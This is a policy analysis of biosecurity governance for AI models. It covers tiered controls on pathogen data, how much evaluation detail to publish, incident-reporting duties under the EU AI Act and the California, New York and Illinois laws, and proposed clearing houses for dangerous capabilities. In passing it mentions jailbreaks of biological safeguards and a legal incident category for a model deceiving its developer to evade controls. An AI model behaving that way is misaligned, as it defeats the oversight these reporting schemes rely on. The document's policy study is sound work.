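IBBIS controls the data from one study. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes controls for a whole class of data, because some information about pathogens could give a biological AI model dangerous capabilities. The proposal develops the data-access part of a call to prevent harmful uses of AI in biology. More than 100 researchers endorsed that call after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where scientists discussed the risks of genetic engineering.

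Medical privacy is one model for restricting access to hazardous data. Scientists already accept that they need permission to study patients' records, and researchers quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) argue that governments can treat a "narrow band" of new pathogen data similarly. The researchers expect almost all biological data to stay open, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) also stresses.

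*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that would divide data into five levels according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records and limits on downloads |
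| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | For people whose identity the provider has verified |
| 3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | For approved uses, in a secure computing system |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than natural ones | For users who pass advance screening, in a secure computing system |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to a trusted research environment instead of downloading the data. This secure system runs the analysis and releases only results that have passed a check. Scientists in England already study patients' records this way through the OpenSAFELY platform. An environment used for AI would also have to prevent people from exporting the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data, because the weights might contain the information the controls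 were meant to protect.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the proposal's supporters then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses that its developers had left out, and its predictions about such viruses improved. This suggests that leaving data out of one model is not enough if anyone can download the same data and train the model on them. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers behind the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it".

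The scheme assumes that a model needs detailed experimental data to learn the most dangerous skills. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, since some models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. If future models can learn enough from ordinary data, the scheme would restrict the wrong data. It would also apply only to new data, so its benefit would be small at first and grow as new experiments went beyond what is already public.

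Researchers have reason to fear delays. The US National Institutes of Health runs committees that decide who may see individual patients' genetic data. They can take months to consider a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and that appealing is difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want an independent Pathogen Data Board with precise rules, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. The rules would cover private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Congress would pay for a shared secure system so that small laboratories could comply. These measures would not work for long unless other countries with major biological laboratories adopted similar rules, because open data can cross borders instantly.

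A pandemic would be the hardest test of the proposal, which would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise admires the proposal doubts that a panel could lift them in time. Scientists shared the first genome sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using data about the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. A panel would have had to lift the restrictions in those first weeks, when nobody knew how serious the outbreak would be.

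This objection is strong against an exception that a committee has to approve, but weaker against an automatic one. The rules could exempt data on any newly discovered human pathogen for six months unless the board objected, while still restricting data on enhanced versions. People would still argue about where to draw that line, because some of the most useful early research on COVID-19 examined how mutations changed the virus.

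Access controls could also benefit scientists. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, recommends managed access largely because American biological data sit in separate, incompatible collections, which slows research. According to a summary by EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, he calls for a pilot programme and a single data-use agreement. Biologists who now have to negotiate with several institutions might prefer a single identity check.

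Carter's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which the non-profit NTI published in January 2026, applies the same principle to the models themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which compares the two schemes, explains that hers would make access stricter for riskier tools. Each scheme would cover a gap in the other. Restricting a model achieves little if anyone can train a similar one on public data, and data restrictions are similarly weak if a model that has already learned from the data is free to download.

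### The dispute over secrecy

Supporters of openness argue that secret evidence may be weak, because outsiders cannot check a test whose questions, answers and methods are all private. A company could exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful, or play one down to avoid delaying a release. Checking can also change how people interpret a result, as it did when Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the transcripts of the Active Site laboratory trial.

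Openness can also make a warning more persuasive. Alexanian said on Microsoft Research's podcast that biologists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design found the screening study much more convincing than earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, because it contained real data. Many of the earlier papers included little data, often because of worries about information hazards. Those worries may have been justified, but without data, readers had little reason to believe the warnings.

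The main argument for secrecy is that publication cannot be undone, whereas a team that withholds a detail today can still publish it next year. When nobody is sure how dangerous a detail is, this is a good reason to share it with only a few people at first.

The case for telling only a few people about a dangerous finding is weaker when the tools behind it are public. Someone else may repeat the discovery before defenders hear about it, and the resulting harm could be as irreversible as harm from a leak. The screening team dealt with both risks by telling the people who could repair the software first and everyone else later.

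People would disagree less about what to publish if they separated the facts that would expose a bad study from the facts that would help an attacker. Readers can often spot weak evidence from the number of participants, the lack of a comparison group or the time the experts had to answer. None of this information helps anyone make a weapon, and the Frontier Model Forum would generally make it public. A developer that cites biosecurity to justify withholding the size of a study therefore deserves suspicion.

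An expert can't tell whether a test question measures a dangerous skill without reading it. One solution is to let an outside specialist read everything and publish a verdict. SecureBio read the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and then published its conclusions. SecureBio describes the review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

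Such a review gives the public an informed second opinion without releasing the hazardous details. Its value depends on the reviewer's independence, and SecureBio is one of a small group of specialists who also test models for the industry. The arrangement would be more convincing if someone other than the developer chose the reviewer and the reviewer could publish a disagreement without the developer's consent.

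The Forum's rules could similarly let a company keep an embarrassing finding private by calling it hazardous, because they name no outside referee and nearly half of the categories can change tier depending on the result.

The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think developers should disclose more when they claim a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they say it has one. If the model really lacks the ability, a description of the test reveals less that an attacker could use. The claim also needs closer checking because a developer may rely on it to release the model with fewer safeguards. If the developer wrongly judges the model safe, the model may help an attacker, while the opposite mistake deprives biologists of some legitimate help.

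Suppose the chatbot in the yeast example had scored 25%, well below the specialists. If the company concluded that the chatbot needed no extra protection, it should publish how many hours the testers spent trying to raise the score and what kinds of tools they used, because the low score could also mean that they had asked the questions badly or had not given the chatbot the right software. The company should still keep most of the questions private, because it may need them to test a later chatbot that can answer them.

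## When must a developer report a finding or an incident to a government?

No law in force requires a developer to tell a government as soon as it discovers that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The European Union and California require reports of serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, but these duties nearly always begin only after someone has died or been injured. Governments receive test results separately, if at all, usually in documents that accompany a model's release.

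### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
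- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single victim is enough to meet the definition of a serious incident. The word "indirectly" in the definition matters in biology because a chatbot could infect someone only through a person who acted on its advice. The definition probably covers such cases, but there is little official guidance. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act, but not general-purpose models. The Commission published a reporting template for those models in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

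The Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company that has signed it must report an incident involving its model within two days for a serious disruption of infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health. It must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises. Signatories must also look for incidents, such as in news reports and research papers, and give users a clear way to report them.

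### Three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with changes that brought it closer to California's law. The governor signed the final version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

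All three laws apply to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Some duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

The laws share a list of four "critical safety incidents":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
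- harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the second is likely to cover a biological attack. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could contribute by, for example, "providing expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form. California uses the same definition, according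 to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*, and so does Illinois.

It is unclear how this applies to a small attack. Suppose a chatbot gives expert help to someone who then makes 12 people seriously ill. On a strict reading, no catastrophic risk has materialised, because the attack had fewer than 51 victims. On a looser reading, the risk did materialise but did less harm than it could have. A cautious company would report the attack, but one that preferred not to would have a reasonable legal argument.

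| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | All frontier developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| What they must report | Serious incidents (four outcomes) | Critical safety incidents (four kinds) | The same four kinds | The same four kinds |
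| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Normal deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
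| If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | 24 hours, as in California | 24 hours, as in California |
| Confidentiality | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law | Exempt from public records law |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

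The state penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model has the same duty to report an incident but faces no fine under these laws if it fails to. Few small companies can afford to train one, though a well-funded start-up might.

The fines are low even for large developers. A first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

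Reports have fairly strong confidentiality protections, but officials may share them with other parts of government. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and public safety before sharing them, while New York lets officials decide whether to consider those risks. New York's law exempts companies' summaries of internal risk from public records law but appears to cite the wrong section, so a journalist might argue that the exemption does not apply.

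The state laws do not require developers of biological AI models to report, because the laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. A virus-design model would not be covered, however much computing power was used to train it. The EU's reporting duty also excludes most biological models.

The state laws may also not last as long as the EU's. IAPP reports that the White House issued an executive order to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. Each state would let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead, but the 2023 federal reporting requirement has lapsed, and it covered test results rather than incidents.

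### A test shows that a model has crossed a biological threshold

Suppose a large developer's tests in March show that an unreleased chatbot could significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon. Nobody has been harmed, so none of the four laws requires an incident report.

The EU comes closest to requiring a report of the finding itself. The Code requires the company to send the AI Office a report before release, called the Model Report in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and the result would belong in it. If the company releases the chatbot in September, the AI Office may learn of the result six months after the testers did. If the company never releases it in Europe, the AI Office may not learn of the result at all.

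In the three states, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a new model. The developer may remove anything that would endanger public safety or reveal trade secrets, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the full version for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will be able to read the unredacted documents.

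Before a model is released, a finding would reach a state government only through a confidential summary, normally due every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of the company's models. It is unclear whether the summary must include biological test results. The drafters seem to have had in mind mainly models that escape oversight inside the company, which is the example they give. A biological test usually measures what a malicious customer could do with the model, so a company could leave the result out. But employees can misuse a model too, and a company that gives thousands of them access before release would have trouble explaining why the result was irrelevant.

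The testers might instead discover the ability after release. The states require a new public report only for a new or substantially modified model, so the company could leave the old report online. It could not repeat the claim that the chatbot lacks the ability, because the states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is unclear under these laws whether leaving an outdated report online counts as such a statement. The EU Code is stricter, because it requires signatories to update the Model Report when they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds.

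A company can also create a reporting duty for itself. All three states require large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for not following it (Illinois will require the framework from 2028). If a company promises in its framework to notify a government when a model crosses a biological threshold, breaking that promise is an offence. This makes formerly voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep them vague. A company can withdraw a promise as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

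### A user gets past a safeguard and nothing follows

Suppose a user jailbreaks the released chatbot and gets detailed answers about a dangerous pathogen, but the company finds no sign that the user acted on them. None of the four laws requires an incident report. Three of the states' four incident categories require actual harm, and the fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, which did not happen here.

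The National Law Review describes an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act that counted a critical failure of technical controls, or unauthorised use of a frontier model, as a safety incident. A serious biological jailbreak could well have fallen under either category, but the final text dropped both. New York's new office may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could restore some of this coverage by regulation.

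In the EU, the company might have to update its Model Report if the jailbreak showed that the biological safeguards were much weaker than the company had claimed. The AI Office could therefore learn of a serious bypass that no American state would hear about. A minor jailbreak that the company fixed the same day would probably not require an update.

A company also can't easily know whether a conversation led to harm. Its staff can read the conversation but can't see what the user does afterwards, and an outbreak months later might never be traceable to a chatbot. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the company has "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, and California's 15-day period starts on discovery. Neither state's reporting rule requires the company to investigate, so a company that looks less carefully may have fewer incidents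 to report.

### A user tries to make a biological agent

In the third case, the company discovers that a customer has bought laboratory supplies and is using the chatbot to try to grow a dangerous pathogen. The customer has not released anything, and nobody is ill. None of the four laws clearly requires the company to report this.

Read strictly, the states' 24-hour rule does not cover an attempt that has hurt nobody, even if it poses an imminent danger to life. The rule applies only to critical safety incidents that pose such a danger, and the list of those incidents does not include an attempt without injury. Counsel Stack reproduces California's version, and the wording in New York and Illinois is almost identical. A court might read the rule more broadly because its obvious purpose is early warning. But the strict reading does not make the rule pointless, since it would still apply when,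 for example, stolen weights have already led to one injury and more may follow.

The answer changes if the customer accidentally infects a neighbour. If the chatbot contributed, a company that follows the EU Code has 10 days to report the neighbour's death, or 15 days to report a serious illness. The three states would probably not require a report, because one victim is far fewer than 51. If the chatbot refused every request, even the EU duty might not apply, because the model didn't lead to the harm, although the refused requests could still be the best evidence available to the police.

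Other laws fill part of the gap. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services that suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the authorities promptly, but it is unsettled whether a chatbot counts as one. American federal law allows but does not require a provider to give the government a customer's messages in an emergency involving danger of death.

The same reasoning applies to the five scientists whose use of Claude was described by Anthropic in September 2026. California's law, the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, almost certainly did not require a formal report unless someone had been harmed.

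### Would wider duties make companies share less?

The laws in the table give little reason for the Frontier Model Forum's worry that reporting duties will discourage sharing. A company that sends a jailbreak to its competitors has not caused a death or injury by doing so, so it has nothing to report. The warning could give a recipient the facts that start its own reporting deadline, but only if the recipient's model had already been involved in an incident.

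The concern would be more serious under a broad law like New York's earlier version. Even then, a company would have had to report a serious bypass whether or not it told its competitors. Knowing about the bypass would create the legal exposure, and telling competitors would only make that knowledge easier to prove. A broad duty might therefore discourage companies from looking for problems or writing them down, which would be worse than discouraging them from sharing. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by barring the use of a voluntary warning as evidence against the company that sent it. The Commission has moved in that direction by clarifying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

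The Forum's warning about broad definitions is more convincing. If every universal jailbreak were reportable, a state office could receive hundreds of reports about a few underlying weaknesses. The Forum wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or types of harm, and wants the reporting of near-misses to stay voluntary.

The states' definitions are concrete, but they are so narrow that the more likely problem is incidents going unreported. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary could include no biological incidents even if companies had banned several would-be attackers that year, and readers might wrongly conclude that there had been none.

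The Forum's objection to short deadlines is weaker. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, but the first report needs little more than the date, a short plain description and the reason the event qualifies. The company doesn't need to have found the cause, can leave out hazardous biological detail, and can amend the report later.

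The main argument for compulsory reporting is that a company with an alarming result has the strongest reason to stay quiet, because it may face a delayed release, lawsuits and lost customers. Officials who hear nothing from a company can't tell whether it has anything to report. New York's legislators made a similar point in the RAISE Act, finding that not all developers voluntarily gave consistent and sufficient information.

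Employee reports are a partial check on companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell officials about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has no duty to report. California has similar protections, but New York's final text has none. Relying on employees would be unwise, because one of them would have to risk a career to report something the company could have reported routinely.

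A better compromise would add two narrow duties and leave the sharing of ordinary jailbreaks voluntary. A developer would have to report when it concludes that a model has crossed the developer's own biological threshold, and when it bans a user for what looks like a real attempt to make a biological weapon. Companies already make both decisions, probably not often, so the reports should be few and the definitions fairly easy to apply.

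The first duty would give companies a reason to set their thresholds higher or to avoid reaching a conclusion. Lawmakers could limit this by requiring a report whenever a company strengthens a model's safeguards because it can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. Several companies strengthened safeguards for this reason in 2025, and such a change is harder to hide than an opinion about a test result.

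## Who should receive reports of dangerous capabilities, and what should happen next?

A duty to report achieves little unless somebody is ready to receive the report and act on it. In the United States, no office has the job of collecting findings about dangerous biological capabilities in AI models and passing them to the people who could respond. Computer security has had similar offices since the 1980s, and the main proposal for AI borrows from them.

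### How computer security handles a flaw

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a procedure for getting software flaws repaired before attackers learn about them. A finder, often an independent researcher, reports a flaw to the software's vendor or to a coordinator that deals with the vendor. The main government coordinator in the United States is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is separate from CAISI, the AI testing centre.

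CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes how the agency collects reports, assesses each flaw with the vendor, works with the vendor on a repair, gives users time to install it, and then publishes an advisory. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, the aim is for the finder, the vendor and the agency to publish at the same time, so that users get clear information they can act on.

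If a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, even if no fix exists. This gives vendors a strong reason to cooperate. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but it also lets users protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the faulty product.

### Where biology differs

This procedure works fairly well for weak safeguards on a hosted model, as OpenAI's repairs after UK AISI's reports showed. It works much less well for dangerous capabilities, because the developer may be unable to remove them without making the model less useful for medicine. The developer can add filters or restrict access instead, but only until it releases the weights.

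The people who must respond to a dangerous capability may have no connection with the developer. Companies that make DNA might have to change how they screen orders, and health agencies might have to look for a particular disease or prepare a treatment. A new vaccine usually takes much longer to produce than a software fix, which a vendor can often issue within weeks. These companies and agencies therefore need to hear about a finding early, perhaps before anyone is sure how serious it is.

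Threatening to publish the finding would not work either, because the details would help attackers far more than the public. A coordinator for biology could instead give the developer a deadline to act before it tells more senior officials. If the developer had done nothing after 45 days, for instance, the coordinator could report the finding to the White House and to every agency with power over the company.

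### A clearing house for dangerous abilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) adapted the software disclosure procedure to AI after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks. They propose a clearing house, called the coordinator, between those who discover dangerous abilities and those who can defend against them. It would handle reports of AI abilities in biology, cyberattacks and escaping human control.

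Finders could be developers, outside testers, government institutes or independent researchers. A developer would have to report certain findings to the coordinator by a deadline, while others could report voluntarily. Each report would name the model and give the results of its dangerous-capability tests, its safeguards and the computing power used to train it. The report would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, because rivals or thieves could use those to copy the model.

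The coordinator's staff would then decide how urgent each report was and who should handle it. O'Brien and colleagues want a version of CISA's system for software flaws, which sorts them by the action they require, from "Track" to "Act". They prefer this to a score out of ten because an official has to decide what to do about a flaw, not only how bad it is. The categories would still need numerical definitions, because one official might think a "high" danger means ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

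Serious reports would go to a standing working group for the type of risk involved. A lead agency would run each group, with other agencies, companies and outside specialists as members. The group would check the finding, plan a response and watch for further progress. Reports of a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council. If no agency was responsible for a risk, the coordinator would handle it until one was.

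O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, and 7 to 67 reports a year for each staff member. The estimate seems reasonable for sorting reports, but it doesn't include the cost of responding to them. Even without that cost, $8 million is not much less than CAISI's entire budget of about $10 million.

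They suggested several agencies that could house the office. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau already received reports under President Biden's 2023 order. The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) had expertise in AI, and companies might have spoken to it more freely because it was not a regulator. CISA knew how to run a clearing house, and the Energy Department had classified laboratories. The export-control bureau lost its advantage when President Trump revoked the order. CAISI now looks like the most natural choice because it already tests unreleased models, but it would need a permanent director and more biologists.

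### An imagined report

Suppose university researchers are testing a new biological AI model a month before its release. Earlier versions designed viruses that almost never worked, but the researchers estimate that a much larger share of the new version's designs would work. Some of its proteins also look so different from known ones that DNA companies' screening would probably miss them. O'Brien and colleagues use a similar case.

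The researchers tell the developer, which has to report the finding to the coordinator. If the developer doesn't, the researchers can report it themselves through a protected channel. The report gives the test results but should not include the designs, because the coordinator doesn't need them to decide where to send the report. The coordinator's staff confirm that the finding concerns biology, mark the report as urgent and pass it to a working group led by the defence and health departments.

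The working group first has to find out whether the researchers are right. In their example, O'Brien and colleagues have a defence laboratory test the finding experimentally. This is the example's least convincing step, because testing whether a designed virus works means making it, and other countries might see such work in a military laboratory as weapons research. A civilian laboratory could test harmless substitutes instead, and the group could start on the cheaper defences without waiting for proof.

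Meanwhile, the group asks the developer to limit the model to people at recognised institutions who have a reasonable purpose. DNA companies and researchers start work on screening that doesn't rely only on similarity to known pathogens. The model could attach a signed certificate to each design, recording what the user asked for, and DNA companies could require that certificate before filling an order. A health agency could use the same model to design vaccines and antibodies.

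In the example, other developers could produce a similar model within 6 to 12 months, and one of them might publish its weights. The restrictions on the first model therefore give the group time to strengthen the other defences, and it should plan to have better screening in place within that period. If the first developer had already published its model's weights, the group would not have this time.

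### Other designs, and which of them exist

When the US AI Safety Institute asked for advice on biological AI models, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended a public-private forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts would share information about them (*Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations*, 2024). A forum suits questions that need discussion, such as which capabilities to test for, but it is less suited to an urgent finding, because someone has to take charge of the case and decide who acts.

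A forum could also help developers recognise a dangerous finding. The Johns Hopkins center points out that tests of a biological model's performance can double as safety tests. For example, a model that predicts which variants of a virus will evade existing vaccines might help a vaccine designer or an attacker, and the same score measures its usefulness to both. A small university group could therefore have a result worth reporting without having run a separate safety test.

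America's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a body through which companies in one industry exchange warnings about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House cyber office were to set it up to share "AI-security threat information". In February 2026 a CISA official said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that existing ISACs should do this work instead of a new body.

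In July 2026, the government opened a clearing house for software flaws called Gold Eagle. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the defence department, and it uses advanced AI models to find flaws so that companies can repair them before attackers exploit them, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Its legal basis is the executive order of June 2026, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that taking part is voluntary. The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearing house, and the White House announced it 42 days after the order. A biological equivalent would probably take longer to set up, because CISA and its partners already had a reporting platform for software flaws.

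| Design | What it handles | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CISA's disclosure programme | Flaws in software and devices, including AI systems | Running |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws, especially those that AI finds | Running since July 2026 |
| AI-ISAC in the Action Plan | Threats to the security of AI | Still under discussion in February; no public sign that it has opened |
| O'Brien and colleagues' clearing house | Dangerous abilities, including biological ones | Not built |
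| Johns Hopkins forum | Risks from biological AI models | No public sign that it exists |

TRAINS, an existing US government taskforce, could become a working group for biology. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes it as a group of officials who study and test AI models for national security risks. Its members come from the commerce, defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, and it has continued to grow under CAISI. It would still need members who can direct a response, such as the agencies that stockpile medicines and monitor disease.

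### What makes people report

Aviation has the best-known system of confidential reporting. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the next year. Many pilots distrusted it because the FAA could punish them for what they reported, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA's staff remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database, and they warn whoever can deal with an urgent hazard. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days normally escapes a penalty. This protection doesn't cover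 crimes or accidents.

A reporting system for AI could copy aviation's separation between the body that receives reports and the body that punishes, but anonymity would be harder to copy. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expect most reports about AI to come from five to ten companies. Anyone who knows the industry could often guess which company's model a report described. Anonymity would better protect individual employees and outside researchers. CISA already lets people who report security vulnerabilities anonymously discuss their cases with it, though it warns that staying anonymous limits how far they can take part.

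Companies can't easily hide their identities, so they need legal protection more than pilots do. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Testers face legal risks too. Someone who gets a model to reveal nuclear secrets might break secrecy laws, and confirming that a model can help make something illegal may involve making it. A safe harbour (a legal promise not to punish people who follow certain rules) could cover a tester who reports promptly and doesn't make anything dangerous.

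At least one recent policy, however, has reduced legal protection for sharing threat information. The US Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure, but Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that its charter omits the liability protections of the council it replaced. Those protections had made executives confident enough to discuss incidents in a group.

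People are also more likely to report if they get something in return. A company that sends a warning may later receive one, which is the idea behind the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. Finders who never hear what happened to their reports have little reason to report again. CISA tells finders about significant changes in the status of their reports without revealing what the vendor told it in confidence. A biological coordinator could do the same by telling a researcher that an agency had confirmed the finding and was acting on it, without naming the defence.

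### The law that protects cyber sharing

American companies that share information about cyber threats have had legal protection since 2015. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short Term Renewal of CISA 2015*. The Act protects companies from lawsuits over sharing these with the government or other companies, provided they follow its rules. It also includes an antitrust exemption and keeps commercial information confidential.

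Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that targeted American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the attack and shared what they learned with 80 other countries. Wiley Rein is a law firm with clients who want the Act renewed, and some of this cooperation might have happened without the Act. But the firm's explanation is plausible, since a company is more likely to admit a break-in quickly if it doesn't fear being sued for sharing the details.

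The Act has become unreliable because Congress now renews it only for short periods. It expired on 30 September 2025 and lapsed again early in 2026, and the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

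Even a permanent version of the Act would leave most biological findings unprotected, because it defines a threat as something that could harm a computer system or the information on it. Details of an attempt to steal a model's weights would qualify, but a finding that a chatbot could help a novice grow a virus would not, because the danger is to people and the computer is working normally.

A jailbreak of a biological safeguard is harder to classify. It exploits a weakness in software, and US law broadly defines a security vulnerability as any attribute that could help someone defeat a "security control". But security controls protect computer systems and their data, whereas a biological safeguard protects the public from what the model might tell a user. A company could reasonably argue that the Act covers the jailbreak, but a court might disagree.

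The House bill would add a definition of AI to the Act, but the Act would still be about cyber threats. Senators Banks and Schiff proposed an antitrust exemption that does mention biological threats, but an antitrust exemption alone would not stop other lawsuits or keep a report out of public records. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a new law modelled on the 2015 Act. For biology, that law would need its own definition of a protected finding, narrow enough that a company couldn't keep an embarrassing fact out of court by calling it a biological warning.

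### Leaks, overload and free riders

A clearing house would hold many companies' findings that could help a biological attacker, so a single theft could do more harm than a leak from one company. The proposal to leave out training methods and model designs protects companies' secrets but does much less to protect the public, since the test results themselves could be hazardous. The coordinator could reduce this danger by keeping only an index of findings, listing how serious each one is and who holds the details. The working group would then get the details directly from the finder. An attacker who stole the index would still learn which models to try, but not how to use them.

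Officials should settle these rules before the first report arrives. When Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). That mistake is serious but recoverable for software, because vendors can fix flaws whose details leak.

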